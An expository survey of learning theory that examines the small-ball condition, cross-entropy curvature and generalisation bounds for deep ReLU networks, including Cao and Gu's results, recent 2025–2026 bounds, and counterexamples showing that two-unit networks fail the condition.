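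Cross-entropy for labels $Y=\pm1$ is $\log(1+e^{-Yf(X)})$, where $f(X)$ is the log-odds of the label 1. The loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct label grows. If $p=1/(1+e^{-f(X)})$ is the predicted probability of the label 1, the curvature of the loss in $f(X)$ is $p(1-p)$ for either label. This is $1/4$ for an undecided prediction and $0.0066$ at a log-odds of 5, where $p=0.993$.

The class of constant functions shows how this affects learning. It is convex and satisfies the small-ball condition with $\kappa=\theta=1$. Suppose the true log-odds is 5. The probability that 100 labels all equal 1 is then 0.51. When they do, raising the constant always lowers the empirical risk, so ERM has no minimiser. We cannot use such a sample to distinguish a log-odds of 5 from one of 10, because their losses at each point are 0.0067 and 0.00005.

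With much larger samples ERM behaves well, but its estimation error is much larger than its excess risk. By the usual large-sample approximation, the estimation error is about $1/(Np(1-p))$, or $150/N$. The excess risk is about half the curvature times this, which is $1/(2N)$ whatever the value of $p$. An analysis based on the $L_2$ distance therefore gives a worse bound when the curvature is low, even where this hardly affects the quality of the predictions.

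Xu and Zeevi apply the small-ball condition directly to cross-entropy, for a class that is convex or contains the true log-odds function. The classical bound depends on the least curvature over every prediction the class can make, while theirs uses only predictions with $|f(X)-Y|\le4\|\xi\|/\sqrt\theta$, where $\xi=f^*(X)-Y$. The exponential factor therefore depends on a typical value instead of the worst one, which is a large improvement if a few predictions are extreme. But the labels are only $\pm1$, so $\|\xi\|$ is at least $\|f^*\|-1$, which is large whenever the best model is usually confident. If the best model always predicts log-odds of 5, $\|\xi\|$ is about 4, and the inverse curvature in their bound is about 26 million, when the true value is 150. Their bound on the squared error contains the square of that 26 million.

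Offset complexity can avoid relying on a fixed lower bound for the curvature. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021) extends it to losses that satisfy a more general convexity condition, closely related to self-concordance, which limits how quickly curvature can change relative to its current size. For cross-entropy, the curvature falls by at most a factor of $e$ when the log-odds changes by 1. The paper shows that variants of ERM that may return a function outside the class can attain fast rates for logistic regression. Many of the bounds also hold for non-convex classes when the star estimator is used.

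## How was it proposed for deep networks, and what came of that?

Cao and Gu (2019) proposed using the small-ball condition for deep networks in a single sentence at the end of *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, where they prove their own bound by other means. They wanted to explain why networks with enough weights to fit random labels still predict well after training on real ones. Most earlier bounds for deep networks covered every network of a given size or norm and ignored how training picks one of them. Cao and Gu proved a bound for the networks that gradient descent finds.

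### Training close to the starting point

In their setting the inputs lie on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and the labels are $\pm1$. The network has $L$ hidden layers of about $m$ ReLU units each,

$$f_W(x)=v^{\mathsf T}\sigma\big(W_L^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1^{\mathsf T}x))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ applies the ReLU to every coordinate. Half the output weights in $v$ are $+1$ and half are $-1$, and they never change. Training draws the hidden weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/m$. It then runs gradient descent on the average cross-entropy loss, moving all the hidden weights at each step a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

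Cao and Gu track progress through the average probability that the network assigns to the wrong label,

$$\mathcal{E}_N(W)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1}{1+e^{Y_if_W(X_i)}} .$$

A misclassified example contributes at least $1/2$, so the share of misclassified examples is at most $2\mathcal{E}_N(W)$.

Their generalisation theorem covers all networks whose weight matrices each lie within a distance $\tau$ of their random starting values. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. If $m$ is large enough and $\tau$ small enough, then with high probability every such network satisfies

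$$\Pr\big(Yf_W(X)<0\big)\ \le\ 2\,\mathcal{E}_N(W)+C\Big(L\tau\sqrt{\tfrac mN}+L^4\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\log m}\Big).$$

The proof relies on the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point $W^{(0)}$:

$$f_W(x)\approx f_{W^{(0)}}(x)+\langle W-W^{(0)},\,\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x)\rangle .$$

The term with $\sqrt{m/N}$ bounds the Rademacher average of this linear part, whose gradients have length of order $\sqrt m$. The other term bounds the largest approximation error on the sample. If $\tau=R/\sqrt m$, the first term becomes $LR/\sqrt N$, which doesn't depend on the width, and the approximation error shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$ up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier norm-based bounds that Cao and Gu compare are of order $R\sqrt{m/N}$ at the same distance, so they get worse as the network gets wider.

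A separate optimisation theorem shows that gradient descent reaches a small $\mathcal{E}_N$ before it leaves this neighbourhood. It assumes a lower bound on the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last hidden layer,

$$\|\nabla_{W_L}\text{loss}\|\ \ge\ B\sqrt m\;\mathcal{E}_N(W)\quad\text{throughout the neighbourhood},$$

with a constant $B>0$ that does not depend on $m$. Training therefore cannot stall while the network still gives the wrong labels much probability. For a small step size $\eta$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\eta B^2m\,\mathcal{E}_N^2/2$. The loss starts at no more than order $\sqrt{\log N}$ and cannot fall below zero, so $\mathcal{E}_N$ must drop to $\varepsilon$ within about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Together these steps move each weight matrix by at most about $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$, which means that $R$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

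With this $R$, and leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on $L$ and $B$, the two theorems bound the classification error by a constant times

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{4/3}m^{1/6}} .$$

The middle term is at most $\varepsilon$ when $N\ge\varepsilon^{-4}$, and the last term is at most $\varepsilon$ when $m\ge\varepsilon^{-14}$. Ignoring constants, the theorem therefore requires $10^8$ examples and a width of $10^{28}$ for an error of 1%. Two adjacent hidden layers of that width have $10^{56}$ weights between them.

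### What the data must satisfy

The gradient lower bound holds whenever the inputs are a fixed distance apart, but $B$ then shrinks like a power of $1/N$. As a result, the error bound no longer falls as the sample grows. Cao and Gu remark that this is to be expected, because the labels of well-separated inputs could still be decided by fair coin flips, in which case no classifier can be right more than half the time.

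They therefore give two assumptions under which $B$ does not depend on $N$. One requires a function of the form

$$f(x)=\int c(u)\,\max(\langle u,x\rangle,0)\,p(u)\,du,\qquad |c(u)|\le1,$$

with $p$ the standard Gaussian density, such that $Yf(X)\ge\gamma$ for some margin $\gamma>0$. This $f$ is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, random input weights $u$ and bounded output weights. The assumption covers every problem that a linear function $\langle w,x\rangle$ separates with a margin, because setting $c(u)$ to the sign of $\langle w,u\rangle$ gives $f(x)\approx0.4\,\langle w,x\rangle$. The alternative assumption takes the separating function from the conjugate kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that arises from an infinitely wide random network with several layers.

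The margin stops the examples' contributions to the gradient from cancelling one another. Moving the weights in a certain direction raises $Y_if_W(X_i)$ for every example at once, at a rate proportional to $\gamma\sqrt m$, so the gradient must be large as long as some labels are poorly fitted. This gives $B$ of order $\gamma$ with the conjugate kernel and of order $2^{-L}\gamma$ with the one-layer separator. With three hidden layers, $\gamma=0.1$ and the conjugate kernel, the factors in Cao and Gu's proof raise the sample size needed for a 1% error from $10^8$ to about $8\times10^{11}$.

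### The announcement

These proofs do not use the small-ball condition. Cao and Gu mention it only in their conclusion, where they write that "we will derive generalization bounds for deep learning based on the 'small-ball' assumption" and cite Mendelson's 2014 paper. They give no such theorem or proof sketch, and they do not say which functions would have to satisfy the condition or what they hoped to gain from it.

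The next few paragraphs are therefore a reconstruction of what such a bound could look like, and are not in Cao and Gu's paper. The natural step to replace is the comparison of $\mathcal{E}_N(W)$ with its true mean. Cao and Gu use symmetrisation and a Rademacher average to bound the largest gap between the two, in both directions, over the whole neighbourhood. A small-ball argument would instead use the squared loss, to which they say their results extend, and would bound the sample average of $h^2$ from below for differences $h$ between networks.

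Near the initial weights $W^{(0)}$, the difference between two networks is approximately a linear function of the gradient, $h(x)\approx\langle u,\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x)\rangle$, where $u$ is the difference in their weights. The small-ball condition would then apply to linear functions of the gradient features, and it is far from obvious that these satisfy it with useful constants. Convexity would not be a problem, because the permitted weights form a convex set and so the linearised networks do too.

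The gain in rate would depend on the noise. The Rademacher average of the linearised class is of order $LR/\sqrt N$ at every radius. The squared version-space radius $r_Q^2$ is therefore at most of order

$$\Big(\frac{32}{\kappa\theta}\Big)^2\frac{L^2R^2}{N},$$

which is a fast rate. Without further knowledge of the features, the bound on the squared noise radius $r_M^2$ is only of order $\sigma LR/\sqrt N$ for noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

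In the noiseless case, the effect on the sample size could be large. With labels $\pm1$, a prediction with the wrong sign has squared loss at least 1, so the classification error is at most the squared error. If some network in the neighbourhood fits the labels exactly, which is a stronger assumption than having a margin, the required sample size is of order $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$ when $R$ can stay fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ when $R$ still has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$. Both rates omit the factor $(32/\kappa\theta)^2$, which is about 116,500 for the Gaussian constants used earlier.

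Allowing unbounded inputs would help mainly in regression, where both the outputs and the targets can be unbounded. For classification, every input can be rescaled to length 1, because these networks have no biases and so doubling an input doubles the output without changing its sign. The wrong-label probability also lies between 0 and 1, so its average concentrates however heavy the tails of the data are.

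The small-ball condition would leave other parts of the theory unchanged. The optimisation theorem concerns only the training loss, so it would still need the gradient lower bound, and hence a margin or something similar. The enormous width comes from the error of the linear approximation, which the small-ball condition does not reduce. That error would need to be re-examined, because it must be small compared with the distances between networks that the sample is meant to reveal.

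### The follow-up

The announced bound does not seem to have appeared. Searches of arXiv found no theorem by Cao and Gu, or by authors who cite them, that carries out the plan, but such searches can miss a result inside a longer paper.

Cao and Gu soon reduced the required sample size by a different method. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019), they show that order $4^L\gamma^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples suffice under the one-layer margin assumption. For a 1% error, this lowers the factor that depends on $\varepsilon$ from $10^8$ to $10^4$. They train with stochastic gradient descent, using each example once. The current network's loss on each new example, measured before the update, is therefore an unbiased estimate of its true risk. Averaging these losses over the run bounds the risk of a network picked at random from the run.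 This argument, called online-to-batch conversion, needs no uniform bound over a class of networks, one-sided or two-sided. It does not work for ordinary gradient descent, which reuses the same examples at every step, so Cao and Gu do not regard the two results as directly comparable.

Some papers connect the small-ball condition with deep learning, but only as motivation. *Benign overfitting without concentration* starts from the observation that deep networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, but it proves a theorem about linear regression. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* describes physics-informed neural networks as the foremost method in its field, but its explicit rates are for finite-dimensional linear classes.

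The term "small ball" can also cause confusion because probabilists use it in a different sense from Mendelson's. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025), which studies small trainable matrices added to a large pretrained model, uses the probabilists' sense. In one step of a proof, it bounds a "small ball probability" to show that a sample average is unlikely to lie extremely close to its true mean.

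### Network bounds of 2025 and 2026

Recent work on network generalisation has mostly kept the assumptions that Mendelson wanted to remove. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) assumes inputs of bounded length and a loss that is bounded and has bounded slope. Its example for regression is the squared error capped at a fixed level, which hides the size of the large errors that heavy tails produce. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) takes inputs from the unit cube and requires a positive distance between the two classes. *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2026) allows unbounded noise in regression, but the noise must have tails as light as a Gaussian's and the inputs must lie in the unit ball.

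Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning*, relax boundedness to the condition that the risk functions have Gaussian or exponential tails, but their proofs still rely on Talagrand's concentration inequality. These assumptions are not very restrictive for classifiers, since the proportion of mistakes is bounded anyway, but they matter for regression with heavy-tailed targets.

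The bound of Yu and colleagues is the easiest to compare with Cao and Gu's, because it also concerns cross-entropy and separated classes. Suppose that a two-layer network of width $m_0$, with all its parameters in $[-1,1]$, classifies every input correctly with margin $c$. Then any wider network that minimises the training loss has a classification error of at most order

$$\frac{m_0}{c\,m}+\frac{d\,m_0}{c\sqrt N},$$

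up to logarithms and a term for the confidence level, provided that $c$ is not larger than $m_0$. An error of $\varepsilon$ needs a width of order $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^{14}$, and a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The result also holds for networks whose training loss is within a constant factor of the minimum. But nothing in it shows that gradient descent finds such a network, which was the difficult half of Cao and Gu's work, and the explicit bound covers only two layers.

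Training tends to produce low-rank weight matrices, which Ledent and colleagues exploit. For $L$ layers of width $m$ and rank $r$, their bound requires a sample of order $mrL^2$, up to logarithms, whereas bounds based on the number of parameters require about $m^2L^2$. With $m=1{,}000$, $L=5$ and $r=10$, this is 250,000 examples instead of 25 million. For matrices that are only approximately low-rank, they replace the rank with a sum of powers of the singular values and tune the power separately for each layer.

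Li and colleagues prove faster rates for shallow networks by penalising the path norm. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this norm is the sum, over all units, of the size of the output weight times the size of the unit's input weights and bias. For smooth enough targets, the squared error is of order $N^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ up to a logarithm, and no method can achieve a faster rate over the corresponding class of functions. The exponent is 0.8 for $d=1$ and 0.57 for $d=10$, and it tends to $1/2$ as $d$ grows. A width of order 400 is enough for $d=10$ and a million examples. The theorem again assumes that training finds the minimiser.

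Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own bound instead of one for the whole class. For a loss between 0 and 1, and in simplified form, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^L(m_l+m_{l-1})\,k_{l-1}}\;,$$

where $m_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $k_{l-1}$ counts the directions that the outputs of the layer before it occupy to a significant extent. A wide layer whose outputs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace therefore adds little.

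Li and Xu object that the bound of Ledent and colleagues relies on low-rank weights, whereas experiments find low rank more in the features that a network computes. Ledent and colleagues regard the two as closely related. If the training inputs to a layer span only $r$ dimensions, some matrix of rank at most $r$ produces the same outputs from them as the layer's weight matrix. But training need not return that low-rank matrix, and the two matrices may produce different outputs on new inputs.

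| Source | Networks | Data | Rate | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | deep, close to initialisation | inputs on the sphere, margin | error $N^{-1/4}$ | Rademacher average |
| Yu and colleagues | two layers | inputs in the cube, separated classes | error $N^{-1/2}$ | Rademacher average |
| Ledent and colleagues | deep, low-rank weights | bounded inputs and loss | gap $N^{-1/2}$ | covering numbers |
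| Li and colleagues | one hidden layer, path norm | inputs in the ball, light-tailed noise | squared error $N^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ | generic chaining |
| Li and Xu | deep | loss in $[0,1]$ | gap $N^{-1/2}$ | generic chaining |

The gap in the table is the difference between test and training loss. Generic chaining is a refined way of covering a class at many scales. None of these theorems assumes the small-ball condition.

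### An open question about features

The nearest thing to a small-ball step is a problem that Li and Xu leave open. In their main theorem, the number of occupied directions depends partly on the unknown true distribution of the features, so they need a further condition to compute the bound from the training sample alone. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of outputs of a layer, and for a unit vector $v$ let $h_v(x)=\langle v,F(x)\rangle$. The condition is that $\|h_v\|^2$ is at most a constant times the sample average of $h_v^2$ in the directions that the sample occupies, and that in the remaining directions $\|h_v\|^2$ is below a constant times the threshold that defines "occupied".

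This is a one-sided requirement of the same kind as Mendelson's lower isometry. Li and Xu suggest proving it through a two-sided estimate of the second moments, but their derivation uses only the lower bound. For a single fixed network, the small-ball theorem would be enough to prove it. If the features satisfy the small-ball condition with constants $\kappa$ and $\theta$, and the radius at which the theorem applies is below the threshold, then the requirement holds with the constant $16/(\kappa^2\theta)$. With $\kappa=1/2$ and $\theta=0.1875$, this is about 341. A factor this large would greatly weaken the result in most applications, but Li and Xu's constants enter their bound mainly through logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 341 is only about 5.8.

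The features are learned from the same sample, so the inequality must hold for all weight settings at once. This is difficult because it requires controlling a much larger class than the linear functions of one fixed feature vector. Li and Xu ask whether light tails or a small-ball assumption on the features would suffice even for two layers, and describe this as a substantive problem rather than a technicality.

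### Do the measures track generalisation?

The numbers in Li and Xu's experiments are still far too large to guarantee anything. As networks trained on MNIST are widened from 6 million to 115 million parameters, the complexity that replaces the sum in their bound falls from $6.4\times10^7$ to $4.8\times10^7$. Even for the widest network, the square root of the ratio of this complexity to the 60,000 training images is about 28, while the loss never exceeds 1. The evidence for the theory is therefore the trend, which also appears in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Between 20 and 110 layers, the complexity falls from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, though it rises at 32 layers, and the gap between test and training error falls from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points.

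Trends like this can be misleading. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to training alter them drastically but barely change the test error. They trained a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and changed one setting at a time. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm starts near $10^5$ and falls steadily as the training set grows. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it fluctuates around $10^{-1}$. With Adam's learning rate lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, it starts above $10^5$ again and falls by four orders of magnitude.

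The path norm also keeps changing after the network has fitted every training label. It slowly declines under gradient descent with momentum but keeps rising under Adam at the higher learning rate, although the test errors remain similar. Zhang and Louis proved a stronger version of this result for networks whose output does not change when their weights are rescaled. A run with a constant learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, computes the same predictor at every step as a corresponding run with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching decay schedule. Yet measures based on the size of the weights can differ between the two runs by orders of magnitude.

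A measure that is stable under changes of optimiser can still fail to track differences in test error between data sets. A common PAC-Bayes measure, which penalises the distance between the trained weights and a distribution fixed in advance, changes much less with the optimiser. But it takes nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differ widely. The measure that did best in these tests uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, so it depends on functions rather than weights. It ranked the three data sets correctly and reproduced how the error falls with sample size. However, it takes no account of training, so it cannot reflect what a network gains by learning features.

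An upper bound can hold and still vary for irrelevant reasons, but such fragility counts against reading it as an explanation. The radii $r_Q$ and $r_M$ depend only on the functions in the class and the distribution of the data, so rescaling the weights without changing the functions cannot change them. However, applying them to trained networks requires choosing a class first, and a class defined by path norm or by distance from the initial weights would reintroduce the same sensitivity.

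## Do neural networks satisfy the condition?

A single ReLU unit without a bias satisfies the small-ball condition for Gaussian inputs, with the same constants in every dimension. The condition fails for networks of two such units and for single units with a bias, because two networks of either kind can agree exactly on nearly all inputs but differ on the rest. The calculations below without a named source do not come from the literature, but each is short enough to check by hand.

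### One unit without a bias

Let $f_u(x)=\max(\langle u,x\rangle,0)$, let $X$ be a standard Gaussian vector, and put $h=f_u-f_v$. Since $\max(s,0)-\max(-s,0)=s$ for every number $s$,

$$h(x)-h(-x)=\langle u-v,x\rangle .$$

The vectors $X$ and $-X$ have the same distribution, so $h(X)$ and $h(-X)$ have the same norm. The triangle inequality then gives $|u-v|\le2\|h\|$. The ReLU has slope at most 1, so $|h(x)|\le|\langle u-v,x\rangle|$. The mean fourth power of $h$ is therefore at most $3|u-v|^4\le48\|h\|^4$. With this bound, the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives $\theta\ge(3/4)^2/48\approx0.0117$ at $\kappa=1/2$.

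A direct argument improves this by a factor of 20. If $\langle u,x\rangle$ and $\langle v,x\rangle$ have the same sign, one of $h(x)$ and $h(-x)$ is 0 and the other has absolute value $|\langle u-v,x\rangle|$. If the signs differ, $|h(x)|$ and $|h(-x)|$ add up to $|\langle u-v,x\rangle|$. In either case $h(x)^2+h(-x)^2$ is at least half of $\langle u-v,x\rangle^2$ and at most all of it, so

$$\tfrac14|u-v|^2\ \le\ \|h\|^2\ \le\ \tfrac12|u-v|^2 .$$

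At least one of $|h(x)|$ and $|h(-x)|$ is $|\langle u-v,x\rangle|/2$ or more. Since $X$ and $-X$ have the same distribution, the probability that $|h(X)|\ge s$ is at least half the probability that $|\langle u-v,X\rangle|\ge 2s$. For $s=\|h\|/2$, the first probability is therefore at least half the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $1/\sqrt2$ in absolute value, which gives $\theta\ge0.24$. The true value of $\theta$ is at most 0.36, because the first probability is 0.36 when $v=0$.

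The direct argument uses only the symmetry of $X$. If the linear functions of a symmetric vector satisfy the condition with constants $\kappa_0$ and $\theta_0$, then single units satisfy it with $\kappa_0/\sqrt2$ and $\theta_0/2$. For the Student vector with 3 degrees of freedom and one common random factor, the constants for single units are 0.35 and 0.225, so heavy tails do little harm.

For Gaussian inputs there is a stronger published result. Xia and Zhou (2025), in *The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function*, ask how well a layer with random weights preserves the distances between its inputs. Weights and inputs play the same role in $\langle u,x\rangle$, so their theorem also describes one unit on $N$ random inputs. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, then

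$$\|h\|^2=\frac{|u-v|^2}2-\frac{\sin\alpha-\alpha\cos\alpha}{\pi}\,|u||v| ,$$

and once $N$ is a large enough multiple of $d$, the sample average of $h^2$ is within a small fraction of $|u-v|^2$ of this value for all pairs $u,v$ at once. Earlier results allowed a fixed additive error, so they could not separate two units closer together than that error. With the relative error of Xia and Zhou, ERM recovers the unit exactly if the target is a single unit and there is no noise.

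### Two units that nearly cancel

Now consider sums of two units, $\max(\langle u,x\rangle,0)+\max(\langle v,x\rangle,0)$. Let one network have the weight vectors $(1,\varepsilon)$ and $(1,-\varepsilon)$ in the first two coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and let both units of the other have the weight vector $(1,0)$. Their difference is

$$h(x)=\max(x_1+\varepsilon x_2,0)+\max(x_1-\varepsilon x_2,0)-2\max(x_1,0)=\max(\varepsilon|x_2|-|x_1|,\,0).$$

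All the units are active when $x_1\ge\varepsilon|x_2|$, where their terms cancel, and none is active when $x_1\le-\varepsilon|x_2|$. The networks therefore differ only in a thin double wedge around the line $x_1=0$, which has probability $\frac2\pi\arctan\varepsilon$ for Gaussian inputs. This probability is 0.0064 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and tends to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does, so the class does not satisfy the small-ball condition for any positive $\theta$.

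This happens with weight vectors of length close to 1, no biases and output weights equal to 1. The same example works for any input distribution with a density. It also works for deeper networks, because both sums are nonnegative, so further ReLU layers can pass them on unchanged.

The proof for one unit fails here because the distance between functions is no longer at least a constant multiple of the distance between weights. For small $\varepsilon$ the norm of $h$ is about $0.65\,\varepsilon^{3/2}$, while the weights of the two networks are $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ apart. The ratio of the norm to the weight distance is about 5% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and tends to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* proves a related result for every activation in practical use. Two functions can be arbitrarily close, even when measured by their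 largest difference, although no weights that produce one are close to any weights that produce the other.

The function $h$ is also a single network with three units, one with a negative output weight. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, use such a network to show that the difficulty of learning must depend on the network's steepness. Multiplying $h$ by $\Lambda=1/\varepsilon$ gives a function with slope about $\Lambda$ that takes values of order 1 but is non-zero with probability only about $0.64/\Lambda$. A sample of far fewer than $\Lambda$ inputs will probably contain none where this function is non-zero.

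The failure depends on the ReLU's kink. If each unit squares its input instead, the difference of two networks with one hidden layer is a quadratic polynomial, whatever their width. For Gaussian inputs, the mean fourth power of such a polynomial is at most 81 times the square of its mean square. The Paley–Zygmund inequality then guarantees a $\theta$ of about 0.007 at $\kappa=1/2$. *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* (2019) uses the same inequality to prove a small-ball property for polynomials of bounded degree in independent coordinates. But each further layer of squares doubles the degree, and for degree $j$ the factor 81 becomes $9^j$, so with three hidden layers the guaranteed $\theta$ is only about $10^{-8}$.

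### One unit with a bias

With a bias, a single unit can be zero on most inputs without cancellation. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $h(x)=\max(x-1+w,0)$, which is the difference between one unit and the zero function. It is non-zero only on $(1-w,1]$, so $\theta\le w$. Its squared norm is $w^3/3$.

Such a function can rarely be nonzero only if it is also small. At distance $r$ or more from zero, $w$ must be at least $(3r^2)^{1/3}$, which is 0.31 for $r=0.1$ and 0.067 for $r=0.01$. So $\theta$ shrinks like $r^{2/3}$ as the required accuracy increases. The two-unit example behaves the same way, with a probability of about $0.85\,r^{2/3}$ at distance $r$.

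For any class of functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1, $\theta$ is at least of this order. Let $M$ be the largest value of $|h|$. If $M$ is below $r^{2/3}$, many inputs must contribute to the norm, and splitting the mean square according to whether $|h|$ exceeds $\kappa\|h\|$ gives $\theta\ge(1-\kappa^2)r^{2/3}$. If $M$ is larger, the slope limit implies that $|h|$ stays above $\kappa M$ on a stretch of length at least $(1-\kappa)r^{2/3}$, or on the whole interval.

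Higher dimensions are less favourable. On the cube $[0,1]^d$, the unit $\max(x_1+\dots+x_d-d+w,\,0)$ is active only in one corner. For $w\le1$, this corner has volume $w^d/d!$ and the unit has squared norm $2w^{d+2}/(d+2)!$. For a unit of norm $r$, the activation probability is therefore proportional to $r^{2d/(d+2)}$. The exponent is 2/3 for $d=1$ and 1.67 for $d=10$. As $d$ grows, it approaches 2, the exponent for an arbitrary bounded class.

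### What a shrinking θ does to the rate

Suppose that the target belongs to the class and the noise is independent, so that the lack of convexity does no harm, and that $R(r)$ is about $r\sqrt{p/N}$, as in a class with $p$ free parameters. The small-ball theorem requires $R(r)\le\kappa\theta r/32$, so $\theta$ must be at least a multiple of $\sqrt{p/N}$. If $\theta$ is proportional to $r^q$, the smallest squared radius that satisfies this is of order

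$$r^2=\Big(\frac pN\Big)^{1/q} .$$

With noise, $\theta$ also enters the bound on the squared error, which for linear regression was proportional to $\sigma^2p/(\theta^2N)$. Putting $\theta=r^q$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r^2=\Big(\frac{\sigma^2p}{N}\Big)^{1/(1+q)} .$$

The table evaluates both formulas at $p/N=0.001$ and $\sigma=1$, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

| $\theta$ at distance $r$ | Example | Squared error without noise | Squared error with noise |
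|---|---|---|---|
| constant | one unit, no bias | 0 | 0.001 |
| $r^{2/3}$ | one unit with a bias on $[0,1]$ | 0.00003 | 0.016 |
| $r^2$ | limit of high dimension | 0.03 | 0.10 |

With a bias on $[0,1]$, the noise-free bound still falls faster than $1/N$, but with noise the rate slows from $1/N$ to $N^{-3/5}$. As the dimension grows, the rate with noise approaches $N^{-1/3}$, which is worse than the slow rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

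These upper bounds can be far too large. In the example on $[0,1]$, a single sample point in the last stretch of length $w$ is enough to distinguish the unit from zero. The largest $w$ for which that stretch is likely to contain no sample points is therefore of order $1/N$, so the squared error without noise is of order $N^{-3}$. At $N=1{,}000$ this is about $10^{-9}$, compared with 0.00003 in the table. Truncating the squares at a fixed level, as Xu and Zeevi do, also avoids much of the loss.

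### Neural shattering

The examples so far show that a class contains troublesome functions, but not that training finds them. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that training can find them. The networks studied have one hidden layer and biases, and are trained by gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the largest curvature of the training loss is at most $2/\eta$, so large steps favour flat minima.

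For inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball, flatness limits a weighted sum of the sizes of the units. A unit whose activation boundary lies at distance $t$ from the centre has a weight in this sum of order $(1-t)^{d+2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For $d=10$ and $t=0.7$, this weight is about $5\times10^{-7}$. Flatness therefore hardly restricts the size of a unit that is active only near the edge of the ball.

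Such a unit is active on a cap cut off by a plane, and in high dimension the cap's probability is tiny. The unit $\max(x_1-1/\sqrt2,0)$ is active on 0.34% of the ball for $d=10$ and on less than $10^{-16}$ of it for $d=100$. The $2d$ caps of this size around the positive and negative coordinate directions do not overlap. If the caps are slightly smaller, the number that can fit without overlapping grows exponentially with $d$.

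Liang, Qiao and colleagues place one unit on each cap and combine them into a large family of functions that are hard to tell apart. They use this family to prove that no method can achieve a squared error below order $N^{-2/(d+1)}$ over the whole class of functions that satisfy the flatness constraint. At this rate, halving the squared error for $d=10$ takes about 45 times as much data. The localised functions therefore make learning slow, unlike the two-unit example, where the networks differ too little to matter much.

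In one experiment, a network with 2,048 units was trained on 512 noisy values of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, each unit was active on at most 10% of the data after training but kept large weights. This is called neural shattering, because the activation boundaries break the data into small pieces. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055.

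Deleting one of these rarely active units gives a network that differs from the trained one on at most 10% of the training inputs. This fraction is the empirical counterpart of $\theta$ for the pair. Weight decay discouraged this behaviour, but limiting the size of the weights cannot restore the uniform condition, because all the weights in the two-unit example are moderate.

### The convex hull

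In the limitations section of *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, Marcondes gives two reasons why the theory does not cover networks with trainable hidden layers. First, his error bound vanishes only if the best function in the convex hull of the function class belongs to the class itself. He writes that this "will hardly hold for neural networks", because their hull is known to be much larger than the class. Second, nobody has shown that the hull satisfies the small-ball condition.

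The two-unit example settles the second point for ReLU networks with two or more units in the first hidden layer. The class fails the condition, so the hull, which contains the class, fails it too.

Single units without a bias form the simplest network class that satisfies the small-ball condition, with $\theta\ge0.24$, but the hull of this class fails the condition. The hull contains the average of the units with weight vectors $(1,\varepsilon)$ and $(1,-\varepsilon)$, which differs from the unit with weight vector $(1,0)$ by exactly half of the function $h$ above.

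Marcondes exempts networks whose hidden layers stay fixed. He also suggests checking the condition only for functions with a small penalty, since the penalty may exclude functions concentrated on rare inputs. Weight decay would not exclude the two-unit example, but a penalty on abrupt changes of slope might.

### A two-sided bound for shallow networks

In *The Restricted Isometry of ReLU Networks*, Goeßmann and Kutyniok (2020) proved a two-sided result for networks with one hidden layer. Their neural restricted isometry property requires the sample average of $f^2$ to lie between $1-s$ and $1+s$ times $\|f\|^2$ for every network $f$ in a class, which is stronger than a lower isometry because it also includes an upper bound.

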